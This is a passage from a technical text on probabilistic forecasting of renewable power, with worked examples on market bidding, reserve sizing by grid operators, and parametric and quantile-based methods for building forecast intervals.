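A risk-neutral seller, who cares only about average revenue, therefore needs only the mean output and the expected price spread, S − D, to choose a bid. The rest of the output distribution doesn't affect the bid, and neither does any correlation between output and price. If the expected spread is −£7 per MWh, for example, the seller should sell 50 MWh more than the expected output. Buying the 50 MWh back for £7 less per MWh earns £350, and the effect on the price costs £175, which leaves an expected gain of £175.

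The same rule applies in hours A and B, so with an expected spread of zero the seller should bid 40 MWh in both. Hour B still costs the seller more, about £37 on average compared with £2 in hour A, because large imbalances move the price further. No choice of bid can reduce this difference.

The mean was not enough in the Danish case because the cost per MWh jumps when surplus turns into shortage, whereas in the competition's formula it changes smoothly. Browell and colleagues note that the real relationship between imbalance and price is neither linear nor certain. If shortages raise the price more steeply than surpluses lower it, the shape of the distribution matters again. The formula is also a poor guide to any market with fixed penalties.

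The results suggest that predicting prices offered more room for improvement than predicting output:

| Bids | Revenue over the competition |
|---|---|
| Winning team (SVK) | £88.88m |
| Exactly the energy produced | £92.0m |
| Best possible, with output and prices known | £105.2m |

A trader with perfect forecasts of output would have earned only about £3 million more than the winner. Perfect knowledge of prices would have added another £13.2 million. No trader could earn all of that, since it requires knowing the price in every half-hour, but it shows how much of the decision depends on something other than the weather at the farm.

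Better forecasts of output still generally went with higher revenue. Among the more accurate teams, each 1 MWh reduction in average pinball loss came with about £180,000 more revenue. There were exceptions. The LSEG Power Team had clearly better forecasts than a student team called Ihubex, with a pinball loss of 25.74 MWh against 29.22 MWh, but earned less, £85.71 million against £87.64 million. An earlier paper on bidding in a European market, *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation*, draws the same distinction between a forecast's statistical quality and its value to the user.

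Some teams tried to profit from the price spread by selling more or less than their median forecast. Three of them earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding the median, or about 0.6% of their revenue, and the rest gained £150,000 or less. Browell and colleagues estimate that a gain of £500,000 is worth as much as a 10% improvement in forecasting. SVK trained a tree-based model to predict the best bid directly from its output forecasts, the calendar and average past prices. SVK moved its bid in the right direction 56% of the time. The runner-up, Rnt, mostly bid its median forecast and earned £88.29 million.

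These rankings cover only three months, during which a cable fault restricted Hornsea's output. Less than £250,000 separated second place from fourth, so the order near the top could easily have been different in another season.

### Where risk brings the distribution back

Few companies are completely indifferent to risk. Suppose a trader must keep the chance of being more than 20 MWh short below 10%. A bid of 40 MWh is safe in hour A, when output never falls below 30 MWh. In hour B, the same bid has a 25% chance of leaving the trader more than 20 MWh short, and the highest bid that meets the rule is just under 28 MWh. The trader cannot apply this rule knowing only the mean, even in a market where bidding the mean gives the highest average revenue.

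A seller needs a distribution to handle limits on the probability or size of losses, but not to handle a simple cap on the size of the bid. If the best bid under the competition's formula is above the cap, the seller should bid the cap.

The competition gives some idea of how much these risks can vary between traders with similar revenues. The last column of the table is the average result in the worst 5% of half-hours.

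| Team | Revenue | Energy sold in advance, relative to output | Average result in worst half-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | £88.88m | 1.01 | −£4,547 |
| UI BUD | £88.07m | 1.03 | −£4,533 |
| quantopia | £87.96m | 0.96 | −£3,431 |
| Ihubex | £87.64m | 1.04 | −£5,518 |

The organisers entered quantopia as a reference. It sold less than it produced, which protects against having to buy power when the whole system is short of it and prices are very high. It earned almost as much as UI BUD, and its average loss in the worst half-hours was 24% smaller. The two teams had different forecasts, so the bidding strategy may not explain all the difference. Teams that took more risk generally earned less.

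Maciejowska and Nitka (2026), in *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets*, used the distribution of profit to make two decisions for a hypothetical German producer with wind and solar farms. The first is what share of its forecast output to sell a day ahead, leaving the rest for the intraday market, which trades closer to delivery. The second is whether to stop production to avoid selling at negative prices.

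In the formula, average profit changes linearly with the share of output sold ahead. A risk-neutral producer should therefore sell everything in whichever market has the higher expected price, and again needs no distribution. A cautious producer might instead choose the share that gives the highest average profit over the worst 10% of outcomes, which requires the joint distribution of errors in output and both prices.

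Maciejowska and Nitka obtained this joint distribution by repeatedly splitting a year of past data at random. They fitted their models on one part and collected the forecast errors on the other, keeping errors from the same hour together. They then added the errors to the new forecasts to get thousands of possible combinations of output and prices, and calculated the profit for each. To decide whether to stop production, the producer chooses a quantile of profit and shuts down if it is below zero. A cautious producer uses a low quantile, and one reluctant to shut down uses a high one.

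On German data from July 2019 to June 2023, dividing sales between the two markets raised average profit and reduced losses in bad hours. But a limit on rare losses is reliable only if the forecast distribution is accurate at its extremes. In the second half of the period, when the gas crisis made prices volatile, the 90% intervals for day-ahead prices contained only 85.7% of outcomes. A company relying on those intervals would have had bad outcomes more often than it had planned for.

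### How grid operators size reserves

Grid operators face a similar decision about how much reserve to hold. They get this reserve by paying power plants, batteries and large consumers to stand ready to change their output or demand at short notice.

Suppose one MW of reserve costs k per hour, and each MWh of shortage that the reserve fails to cover costs v. One more MW is worth having as long as

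P(shortage > reserve) > k / v

If reserve costs €5 per MW for an hour and uncovered shortage costs €500 per MWh, the operator should accept a 1% chance of running out, which means holding reserve equal to the 99% quantile of the shortage. Operators rarely calculate the cost of running out this way. They usually hold enough reserve to cover the shortage with a fixed probability, and European rules set a minimum of 99%.

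Suppose that hours A and B are equally common and that the wind forecast of 40 MW is the only source of error. Output has a 1% chance of falling below 30.2 MW in hour A and below 0.8 MW in hour B. Covering 99% of outcomes therefore takes 9.8 MW of reserve in hour A and 39.2 MW in hour B, an average of 24.5 MW. An operator who held the same reserve in every hour would need 38.4 MW to cover 99% overall, so varying the reserve reduces the average by 36%. The fixed reserve covers every outcome in hour A but only 98% in hour B, where the varying reserve covers 99%.

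The Belgian operator Elia uses a method of this kind to estimate the possible imbalance for every quarter-hour of the next day (Elia, 2024). It searches two years of records for quarter-hours with a similar time of day and similar forecasts of wind, solar power, demand and temperature. It sorts the records into 15 groups and takes the group that the coming quarter-hour belongs to. It also takes the 3,500 most similar records, about 5% of the total. Elia uses both selections to form a distribution of the system's imbalance.

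It then combines this distribution with the chances that power plants or the cable to Britain will fail, and takes the 99% quantile separately for shortage and surplus. Before 7 am each day, it sets the reserve for each four-hour block of the next day at the highest requirement for any quarter-hour in that block.

The reserve must also be large enough to cover both the biggest single failure and 99% of the imbalances in the historical record. These two minimums limit how much Elia can save on a calm day. They are probably a sensible precaution, because the estimate of the 99% quantile depends on the most extreme 1% of similar records, which is only about 35 of 3,500. However, the biggest single failure does not include offshore wind farms shutting down together in a storm, so other parts of the system have to protect against that.

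*Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, a Belgian proof of concept from 2019, found that sizing reserves daily improved reliability management and required less capacity on average than a fixed yearly amount. Elia was sizing reserves daily by December 2021, according to its *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021).

Other operators use quantiles without tying them to the weather. *Délibération n°2026-56* (CRE, 2026) describes a new method that the French energy regulator approved in March 2026 for the grid operator RTE. RTE will take the 1% and 99% quantiles of past imbalances, separately for the summer and winter halves of the year and for each four-hour block of the day. It planned to start in the last quarter of 2026. Hours A and B would get the same reserve under this method if they fell in the same season and four-hour block. The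 Dutch rules for automatic reserves, published in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2026), similarly use the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of short-term fluctuations.

Using quantiles can increase the amount of reserve required. RTE previously sized its slower upward reserve to cover the largest single failure, and two companies that responded to its consultation pointed out that the new method produced higher requirements. The regulator, CRE, still supported the change. From 2029, RTE will have only 30 minutes instead of an hour to balance the system after cross-border trading closes, which is too short for many of the slow power plants it now relies on. CRE also welcomed the choice of 99%, the lowest level European rules allow, because a higher one would cost consumers more.

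The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) used to estimate forecast uncertainty by taking quantiles from a histogram of past errors, regardless of the current forecast. In February 2023, it switched to quantile regression, which makes the estimate depend on the forecast. This method fits a formula for the chosen quantile by minimising the pinball loss (CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, 2023). CAISO first estimates the uncertainty in demand, wind and solar power separately, then uses the results to estimate the uncertainty in net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar output (CAISO, 2025).

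CAISO compared the two methods against a coverage target of 95% and reported that varying the reserve gave similar coverage with a lower average requirement. But CAISO (2023) also found a large difference in coverage between the methods on the days when power was scarcest, and raised concerns about extreme heat. Similar coverage over a whole year matters less if the misses fall on those days, when running out would do the most harm. The market monitor's review also includes a chapter on technical errors in the new method.

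CAISO now also uses the approach for day-ahead reserves. On 1 May 2026, it introduced a new day-ahead market with the utility PacifiCorp (CAISO, *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report*, 2026). In its report for June, CAISO (2026) says that reserve requirements followed the uncertainty in net demand, and that sharing reserves across a wider area reduced the total. Because this reduction came from the larger area, it does not measure how much the forecasts themselves saved.

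### Why many users still work with one number

Market rules give producers a reason to stay near the point forecast. Zugno and colleagues explain that grid operators use bids to plan the system and want them to reflect what each producer expects to deliver. A bid near zero from a farm that expects strong wind may be the best quantile, but to the authorities it can look like an attempt to exploit the market. Traders have also bid point forecasts for years and trust them. The quantile bid was limited to 20% either side of the point forecast partly because of these concerns.

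A strategy that works for one small producer may also fail if everyone adopts it. If all the wind farms expect the system to be short of power and sell less than they expect to produce, together they could turn the shortage into a surplus, and each would pay the penalty it was trying to avoid. Zugno and colleagues warn that widespread use of their strategy could destabilise the system. This objection applies to trading on expected penalties, but much less to using distributions to size reserves.

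Another difficulty is that a distribution covers only the risks the forecaster thought to include. On 23 March 2024, Hornsea 1 stopped producing for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative. None of the competition teams predicted this, and none reported a method for handling negative prices, which affected 37 hours of the contest. A point forecast would have missed these stoppages too, but a user who trusts a stated probability may be less prepared for them.

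Some operators publish a range without saying how likely it is. AESO's *Day Ahead Wind & Solar Power Forecast* (2024), a monthly chart for Alberta, shows a "most likely" forecast between a minimum and a maximum. In November 2024 the minimum and maximum were 876 MW apart on average. The range gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but without a stated probability nobody can use it to calculate a 25% bid or a 99% reserve, or check whether it contains as many outcomes as it should.

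The benefits also depend on how people respond to the forecast. In the Dutch and Danish simulations, a formula chose every bid, so we cannot learn from them whether a trader or a control-room engineer would decide better after seeing a range. The British competition is a little closer to real behaviour, because every team had to produce nine quantiles for each half-hour and could use them as it liked. Several of the best teams still mostly bid the median. In that market the median was close to the best bid whenever the expected price spread was small, so we can infer little from their choice about what traders would do in a market where the rest of the distribution matters.

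## Parametric intervals: assuming a shape for the distribution

A parametric forecast assumes that the predictive distribution has a known shape, such as the bell curve of the normal distribution. A few numbers, called parameters, then determine the whole curve. The forecaster chooses the shape and uses past forecasts and outcomes to learn how the parameters depend on the weather forecast. For a new hour, the forecaster calculates the parameters from the weather forecast, and the 90% interval runs from the curve's 0.05 quantile to its 0.95 quantile.

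Assuming a shape for the distribution largely avoids the problem that no past hour exactly matches the coming one, because every past hour helps to estimate the same few coefficients. But the intervals will be wrong if output doesn't follow the assumed shape.

### Why the normal distribution fits badly near zero

Output, measured as a share of capacity, lies between 0 and 1. A normal distribution has two parameters, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, and its 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. If the forecast for an hour of light wind has μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.15, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.40, and the distribution assigns a 16% probability to negative output, which is impossible. A σ of 0.15 is realistic, as *Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that the standard deviation of day-ahead errors typically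 lies between 0.135 and 0.268.

Cutting the interval off at zero repairs the lower end but not the upper one. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1 and can be lopsided. Its density is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

For a mean m and variance v, the parameters are

K = m(1 − m) / v − 1, a = mK, b = (1 − m)K

With the same mean and variance as the normal forecast, K is 4.67, a is 0.70 and b is 3.97. The beta distribution's 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.46. If the beta curve is right, output exceeds 0.40, the upper end of the normal interval, about 8% of the time rather than the intended 5%. The normal interval still contains 92% of outcomes, so a check of its overall coverage would hardly reveal a problem. But all the misses are above the interval, so an operator who uses its upper end to prepare for a surplus would be underprepared more often than planned.

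Errors pooled over many hours can look closer to normal than this, which is one reason the 2024 study models errors instead of output. But pooling can hide skew. Errors are skewed in opposite directions for low and high forecasts, as the Texas data showed, so the skews partly cancel when pooled. The forecaster needs the distribution for the coming hour, which may be strongly skewed even if the pooled one is not.

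*Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) uses the beta distribution because power data are bounded and skewed, and their variance changes with the mean. *SOPF-Based Adaptive Droop Control for Hybrid AC--HVDC Grids Under Offshore Wind Uncertainty* (2026) divides the power curve into zones, corrects the point forecast by the average error in its zone, and uses the result as the mean of a beta distribution. The beta distribution is flexible enough to roughly describe a storm in which a farm produces either full power or none, because its curve peaks at both ends when its shape parameters, a and b, are both below 1.

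### Giving zero and full output their own probability

A beta distribution still gives no probability to an output of exactly zero, whereas the Australian farm described earlier produced nothing in 9% of the test hours. The distribution in the example gives an 11% probability to outputs below 1% of capacity, but all of those outputs are above zero.

Censoring solves this by moving all the probability below zero to zero, and all the probability above full output to full output. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The censored normal distribution is

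F(x) = 0 for x < 0

F(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ) for 0 ≤ x < 1

F(x) = 1 for x ≥ 1

It gives zero output a probability of Φ(−μ / σ) and full output a probability of Φ((μ − 1) / σ). These probabilities at single values are called point masses. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025) use this distribution for solar plants in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*.

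Truncation instead discards the probability outside the limits and scales up the rest:

F(x) = [Φ((x − μ) / σ) − Φ(−μ / σ)] / [Φ((1 − μ) / σ) − Φ(−μ / σ)]

Truncation creates no point masses, so it suits quantities that are rarely exactly zero. Forecasters often use it for wind speed, truncating only at zero because wind speed has no fixed maximum.

The table compares the four distributions. The censored and truncated curves use μ = σ = 0.15.

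| Distribution | Mean | 90% interval | Probability of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0 |
| Beta, same mean and variance | 0.15 | 0.003 to 0.46 | 0 |
| Censored normal | 0.16 | 0 to 0.40 | 16% |
| Truncated normal | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0 |

In light wind, censoring and truncation both raise the mean above μ, so a forecaster who sets μ equal to a point forecast of the mean will forecast too much power. It is better to estimate μ and σ with the limits already in place.

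### Stretching the scale with a logit transformation

Another solution is to transform output onto a scale without limits, use a normal distribution there, and transform the interval back. Pinson (2010), in *On probabilistic forecasting of wind power time-series*, introduced the generalised logit transformation for this purpose:

y = ln(x^ν / (1 − x^ν)), with ν > 0

As output x approaches 0 or 1, y goes to minus or plus infinity. If y has a normal distribution, x has a generalised logit-normal distribution. Pierrot and Pinson (2020), in *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting*, give its density:

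f(x) = ν / (σ√(2π) × x(1 − x^ν)) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The factor ν / (x(1 − x^ν)) is the rate at which y changes with x. To get an interval, the forecaster converts the normal quantiles of y back to output with x = (1 + e^(−y))^(−1/ν).

The advantage is that a constant σ on the transformed scale gives narrower intervals near the limits. With ν = 1 and σ = 0.5, a forecast with a median of 50% of capacity has a 90% interval from 31% to 69%. If the median is 5%, the interval runs from 2.3% to 10.7%. Values of ν other than 1 make this pattern asymmetric. At the Danish offshore wind farm Horns Rev, Pinson chose ν = 3.2, which puts the greatest uncertainty at about 64% of capacity instead of 50%.

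Exact zeros need separate treatment because their logarithm is infinite. Pinson treats any output below a small threshold ε as zero, with ε = 0.001 at Horns Rev. If y(ε) is the transformed threshold, the probability of zero output is Φ((y(ε) − μ) / σ). For example, with ν = 1, μ = −5 and σ = 1.5, the median output is 0.7% of capacity and the probability of zero output is 10%. A similar threshold just below capacity gives the probability of full output.

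Pinson tested this distribution on eight months of ten-minute-ahead forecasts. He scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole distribution in the units of the forecast, so lower is better. The average CRPS was 1.86% of capacity, against 2.01% for a censored normal distribution. The censored normal was also confined to the range from zero to full output, so those limits can't explain the whole gain. Its σ did not depend on the level of output, which made its intervals too wide near zero and full output. A censored normal whose σ varied with output might have closed much of the gap.

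Pierrot and Pinson compared normal and generalised logit-normal forecasts for Anholt, another Danish offshore wind farm. They tested each with fixed coefficients and with coefficients updated after every observation. The table gives the average CRPS for forecasts ten minutes ahead, as a percentage of capacity.

| Distribution | Fixed coefficients | Updated coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 1.23 |
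| Generalised logit-normal | 1.21 | **1.06** |

Either change alone reduced the score by about 5%, while the two together reduced it by 17%. With updating, the point forecasts were almost equally accurate, with an RMSE of 2.70% for the logit-normal model and 2.72% for the normal one. A better shape can therefore matter a lot to someone who uses the intervals, even if it hardly improves the mean forecast.

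*Adaptive Bayesian Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* (Shen, Browell and Castro-Camilo, 2025) combines the transformation with Bayesian estimation and a new way of updating ν as data arrive. This method consistently achieved a better CRPS than the benchmarks on four years of data from more than 100 British wind farms. But the transformation doesn't always help. In *Continuous and Distribution-free Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting* (2022), logit-normal intervals stayed within the limits but were sometimes needlessly wide, because the model applied the same transformation in all weather. In that study's very short-term test, normal and logit-normal forecasts did about as well as more flexible ones.

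### Ensemble model output statistics

The parameters also have to reflect how uncertain the weather is. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) does this by calculating them from the mean and spread of an ensemble. Kocsis and Baran use it to forecast wind speed with a truncated normal distribution, in four steps:

1. Calculate the mean f̄ and variance S² of the 50 ensemble members for one weather station and lead time.
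2. Set μ = a + b²f̄ and σ² = c² + d²S².
3. Choose the a, b, c and d that give the lowest average CRPS over the previous 60 days.
4. Put the new ensemble's mean and variance into the formulas, and read the interval off the resulting curve.

The coefficients a and b correct errors in the ensemble's average. The term c² is the uncertainty that remains when all members agree, and d² determines how much their disagreement adds to it. If past disagreement was only weakly related to the size of errors, the fitted d will be close to zero. Squaring b, c and d prevents negative weights and variances.

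Suppose the fitted formulas are μ = 0.5 + 0.9f̄ and σ² = 1 + 1.5S², with wind speed in m/s. If the ensemble mean f̄ is 8 m/s and the standard deviation S is 1 m/s, μ is 7.7 m/s and σ is 1.6 m/s, so the 90% interval runs from 5.1 to 10.3 m/s. If the members are more spread out, with S equal to 2 m/s, the interval widens to 3.3 to 12.1 m/s. The forecaster still has to convert the wind speed distribution to power.

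The same method works with other families. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) uses a log-normal distribution because its heavier upper tail suits high winds. For power, Dantas and Browell convert each ensemble member to a power forecast before applying EMOS. They use the members' mean and standard deviation to set μ and σ for a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero:

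shape = μ² / σ², rate = μ / σ²

A gamma distribution has no upper limit, so they move any probability above full output to a point mass at full output. They also tried a truncated normal distribution, but the gamma had the lower CRPS.

### Maximum likelihood or minimum CRPS

Maximum likelihood is the classical way to estimate parameters. It chooses the values that make the observed outcomes most probable, by minimising the average of −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is now the outcome. For a normal distribution, apart from a constant, this is

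log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a few very large errors can strongly influence σ. For outcomes far from the forecast, the CRPS grows only in proportion to the error.

Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 MW in 95% of hours and 30 MW in the rest, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance which hours will have the wider spread. The forecaster fits a single normal distribution with mean zero to all the errors.

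| Fitting method | Fitted σ | 90% interval | Actual coverage of 90% interval | Actual coverage of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 8.3 MW | ±13.6 MW | 96% | 98% |
| Minimum CRPS | 5.4 MW | ±8.9 MW | 89% | 96% |

Minimum CRPS gives a better 90% interval here, but its 99% interval misses nearly four times as often as it should. No value of σ gets both intervals right, because the errors don't have a normal shape. If the assumed shape were right, both methods' estimates would approach the true parameters as data accumulated, and maximum likelihood would usually be more precise for the same amount of data.

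When the training data included extremely high winds, minimising the CRPS still sometimes gave Kocsis and Baran a large negative μ and a very large σ, which ruined the forecasts. They dealt with this by penalising large coefficients. A normal curve truncated far above its centre looks much like an exponential distribution, so the fit probably produced these values because they give a heavier tail than a truncated normal usually has.

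### Neural networks that output parameters

EMOS formulas are simple, and adding many inputs can easily cause overfitting. A distributional regression network replaces the formulas with a neural network whose outputs are the parameters of the distribution. Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, explain that such a network can model nonlinear relationships and use a much wider range of weather inputs.

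Mayer and colleagues built such a network for solar power, with the ensemble members' power forecasts as inputs. It has three hidden layers and two outputs, the μ and σ of a censored normal distribution. To keep σ positive, the network passes a raw output z through ln(1 + e^z). Training minimises the average CRPS, and the final forecast averages μ and σ from ten separately trained networks. Its CRPS was 2% lower than that of EMOS. The gain might be larger with more weather inputs, but a network has many more weights to estimate and typically needs more data.

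A network can move and widen a curve, but the curve still belongs to the chosen family. In Gneiting and colleagues' example of hourly sunlight forecasts, the network's truncated normal curves were almost symmetric, while methods that assumed no shape tended to give skewed distributions.

### What a fixed shape gains

Having few parameters helps most when data are scarce. Sixty days of data give only 60 outcomes for a given station and lead time, and only about three of them should fall below the 0.05 quantile. EMOS uses all 60 to estimate its four coefficients, so Kocsis and Baran could fit a separate EMOS model at each of more than 9,000 stations. Quantile regression, which assumes no shape, had many more coefficients, and to fit it they had to pool data from similar stations.

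In autumn 2025, EMOS had a lower average CRPS than quantile regression for forecasts up to a week ahead, though the difference was statistically significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression was significantly better at the lower end of a 90% interval (level 0.05) for every lead time, and at the upper end (level 0.95) beyond a week. EMOS may therefore be the better choice for the distribution as a whole but still give a worse lower end. The test covered wind speed in a single season, so the results could differ for power.

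A parametric curve also provides probabilities for events too rare to count. Dantas and Browell needed this even for their quantile methods, which stopped at levels 0.05 and 0.95. Beyond those levels they attached a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes. If output passes the outer quantile, the probability that it does so by more than z is

(1 + ξz / ψ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ψ sets the scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. They fitted the upper and lower tails separately. The tails of a single normal curve, by contrast, depend mostly on data from ordinary hours, so they can be smooth but badly wrong.

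### When the shape is wrong

The Belgian offshore study *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* shows where assuming a normal distribution harms forecasts most. One of its models uses decision trees, fitted by maximum likelihood, to predict the distribution's μ and σ. Two others, a quantile method and a diffusion model that generates random samples of possible output, assume no shape. All three were trained on data from 2021 to 2023 and forecast output for 2024 a day ahead. The table gives the average CRPS across nine farms, as a percentage of capacity.

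| Forecast wind speed | Normal distribution | Quantile method | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to start the turbines | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| On the rising part of the power curve | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| High enough for full output | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The normal model did almost as well as the others on the rising part of the curve, where output can move in either direction. But in very light wind its score was at least twice as high as theirs, and on one such day its intervals included negative output. The model used a plain normal distribution, without censoring or a transformation, so these results may not hold for other parametric models. The study suggests trying a beta distribution or a mixture of several normal distributions.

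A mixture makes the choice of family less important. Dantas and Browell's method puts a normal curve around each of the fifty ensemble members' power forecasts and combines the curves. The result can be skewed or have several peaks. Replacing the normal curves with gamma curves barely changed the forecasts.

Choosing a single family is harder because the best one can vary between farms and over time. The upper limit on output can also change. Pierrot and Pinson point out that curtailment lowers a wind farm's maximum output. A solar plant's limit changes throughout the day because output can't go much above what a clear sky allows, and in the morning that is far below capacity. Censoring at full capacity doesn't account for these changes.

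In Hungary, Mayer and colleagues found that their parametric models were less accurate overall than the best quantile methods. On mornings with a clear-sky forecast, the parametric models gave narrow intervals, while the quantile methods allowed for much lower output in case cloud appeared. A censored normal can cover those lower outputs only by lowering μ or raising σ, and raising σ also widens the interval upwards, towards outputs that the panels cannot reach at that hour.

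## Intervals without an assumed shape

Non-parametric methods take the shape of the forecast distribution from past data, so nobody has to choose a curve. If the distribution of output in similar hours was lopsided or included many zeros, the forecast distribution will too. The simplest methods collect the outcomes of similar hours and count how many fell below each level. Quantile regression, now the leading method in renewable energy, instead fits a model for each quantile.

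### Adding past errors to a point forecast

A forecaster with a point forecast and a record of its errors can build an interval in four steps:

1. Calculate the error, output minus forecast, for every past hour.
2. Keep the errors from hours like the coming one, for example those with the same lead time and a forecast within 5 MW of the new one.
3. Add each of these errors to the new forecast and sort the results.
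4. Read off the quantiles. With m sorted values, the k-th lowest estimates the quantile at level k / (m + 1).

Suppose the forecast is 40 MW and the errors in 19 similar past hours ranged from −18 to +27 MW. Adding the lowest and highest errors to the forecast gives estimates of the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, so the 90% interval runs from 22 to 67 MW. It extends further above the forecast than below it because the largest positive error was bigger than the largest negative one.

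The second step matters most. Adding the same errors to a forecast of 10 MW would give an interval from −8 to 37 MW, which includes impossible negative output. But a stricter definition of "similar" leaves fewer errors. With only nine errors, even the range from lowest to highest is an 80% interval, so a 90% interval can't be built from them.

This method works with any point forecast, including one from a supplier that keeps its model secret. Kaack (2017) evaluates such methods for long-term energy projections, which usually come without probabilities.

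### Smoothing the past outcomes

Counting past outcomes gives a distribution that jumps at each of them. Kernel density estimation smooths it by replacing each past output yᵢ with a small bump, often a normal curve, and adding the bumps together:

f(y) = sum over i of wᵢ × K((y − yᵢ) / h) / h

Here K is the shape of the bump, h is its width and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Recent hours, or hours with similar weather, can be given larger weights. Haben and Giasemidis (2016), in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*, first forecast electricity demand using weights that decayed with age, then improved the forecasts by also accounting for temperature or the time of the week.

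If h is too small, the curve follows random variation in the sample. If it is too large, the intervals become too wide, because smoothing with a normal curve adds h² to the variance. When h is 5 MW, past outputs with a standard deviation of 10 MW give a forecast with a standard deviation of 11.2 MW. The bumps also extend beyond the limits of output. With the same h, a bump centred on 2 MW has 34% of its area below zero, so the forecaster has to cut it off at zero or smooth on a transformed scale.

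### Past hours with similar weather

An analogue method compares whole weather forecasts. The forecaster measures how far each past forecast was from the new one, for example with

distance = sum over j of wⱼ × |new xⱼ − past xⱼ| / sⱼ

where xⱼ is a weather variable such as temperature, sⱼ its standard deviation and wⱼ its importance. The outcomes that followed the nearest past forecasts then serve as an ensemble. Elia's search for similar quarter-hours, described earlier, works on the same principle.

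Gneiting and colleagues compared analogues with neural networks for day-ahead forecasts of hourly sunlight at seven American stations. They trained on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 2020. The analogue ensemble had 11 members, so the range from lowest to highest was an 83% interval. The reference method's only input was the sunlight expected under a clear sky, and it assumed only that a higher clear-sky value shifts the whole distribution upwards. The table gives averages over the seven stations, in watts per square metre.

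| Method | CRPS | Width of 83% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-sky reference | 71.8 | 364 |
| Analogues | 53.1 | 262 |
| Network with truncated normal curves | 49.7 | 206 |
| Network with no assumed shape | 48.3 | 237 |

The truncated normal network had the narrowest intervals, but at six of the seven stations they contained less than 83% of outcomes. The network with no assumed shape was well calibrated and had the best CRPS at every station.

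Analogues probably did worse than the networks because good matches are rare. Suppose a past hour counts as a match only if it is among the closest 20% on each of five unrelated weather variables. Then about 0.03% of past hours (0.2⁵) qualify, or about eight hours in three years. Real weather variables are related, so more hours would match, but each extra variable still makes close matches rarer.

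### Quantile regression

Quantile regression uses all past hours at once. As CAISO does for its reserves, the forecaster fits a model for the chosen quantile by minimising the pinball loss. The simplest model is linear:

quantile at level τ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each level has its own coefficients. Suppose x is the power-curve forecast for a 100 MW farm, and the fitted quantiles are 0.6x − 4 at level 0.05 and x + 12 at level 0.95. They form a 90% interval, from 8 to 32 MW when x is 20 and from 20 to 52 MW when x is 40. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that each quantile is a linear function of x. More flexible models relax that assumption.

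A quantile regression forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past hours into groups by tests such as whether the forecast wind speed is above 8 m/s. The forecaster finds the coming hour's group in every tree, pools the past outcomes from those groups and takes quantiles of the pool. The method is therefore much like an analogue method in which the importance of each weather variable is determined from the data.

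Gradient-boosted trees add up many small trees. Training starts from a rough forecast of the quantile and repeats three steps:

1. Mark each past hour with τ if output was above the current forecast, and with −(1 − τ) if it was below.
2. Fit a small tree that predicts these marks from the weather.
3. Add a fraction of the tree's prediction to the forecast.

At level 0.9 the marks are 0.9 and −0.1. If 30% of outcomes in some kind of weather are above the forecast, the average mark is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the next tree raises the forecast there. The average is zero when exactly 10% of outcomes are above the forecast.

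A neural network can produce all the quantiles at once, with one output for each. Mayer and colleagues trained a network with 51 outputs to forecast solar power. The pinball loss has a corner at zero error, which can disrupt training, so they replaced the corner with a tiny smooth curve.

### When quantiles cross

A quantile at a higher level can never be below one at a lower level, but fitting a separate model for each level doesn't enforce this. Suppose the quantile at level 0.90 in the linear example is 1.1x + 6. When x is 70, this quantile is 83 MW, but the quantile at level 0.95 is only 82 MW. Output would then have a 95% chance of staying below 82 MW but only a 90% chance of staying below 83 MW, which is impossible.

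Two lines with different slopes always cross, and here they cross at x = 60. Predictions from separately fitted trees and networks can also cross, because each model fits different noise in the data. The two ends of a 90% interval are usually too far apart to cross, so the problem mostly affects neighbouring levels and situations with few past examples.

The easiest repair is to sort the quantiles, which makes 82 MW the 0.90 quantile and 83 MW the 0.95 quantile. Whatever the output turns out to be, sorting two crossed quantiles lowers the sum of their pinball losses by the difference in level times the size of the crossing, which here is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 MW. Another repair, isotonic regression, finds the closest set of values that never decreases as the level rises. It would set both quantiles to 82.5 MW.

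Forecasters can also rule out crossing from the start. A Bernstein quantile network produces the coefficients a₀ to aₙ of a curve that gives the quantile at every level:

Q(τ) = sum over j from 0 to n of aⱼ × C(n, j) × τʲ × (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The curve never falls if no coefficient is smaller than the one before it, so the network outputs a₀ and the non-negative increases from each coefficient to the next. With n = 1, a₀ = 30 and a₁ = 50, the curve is 30 + 20τ, which is the distribution for hour A. Larger values of n allow much more varied shapes, and Mayer and colleagues tried values from 6 to 15.

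### GEFCom2014 and a common standard

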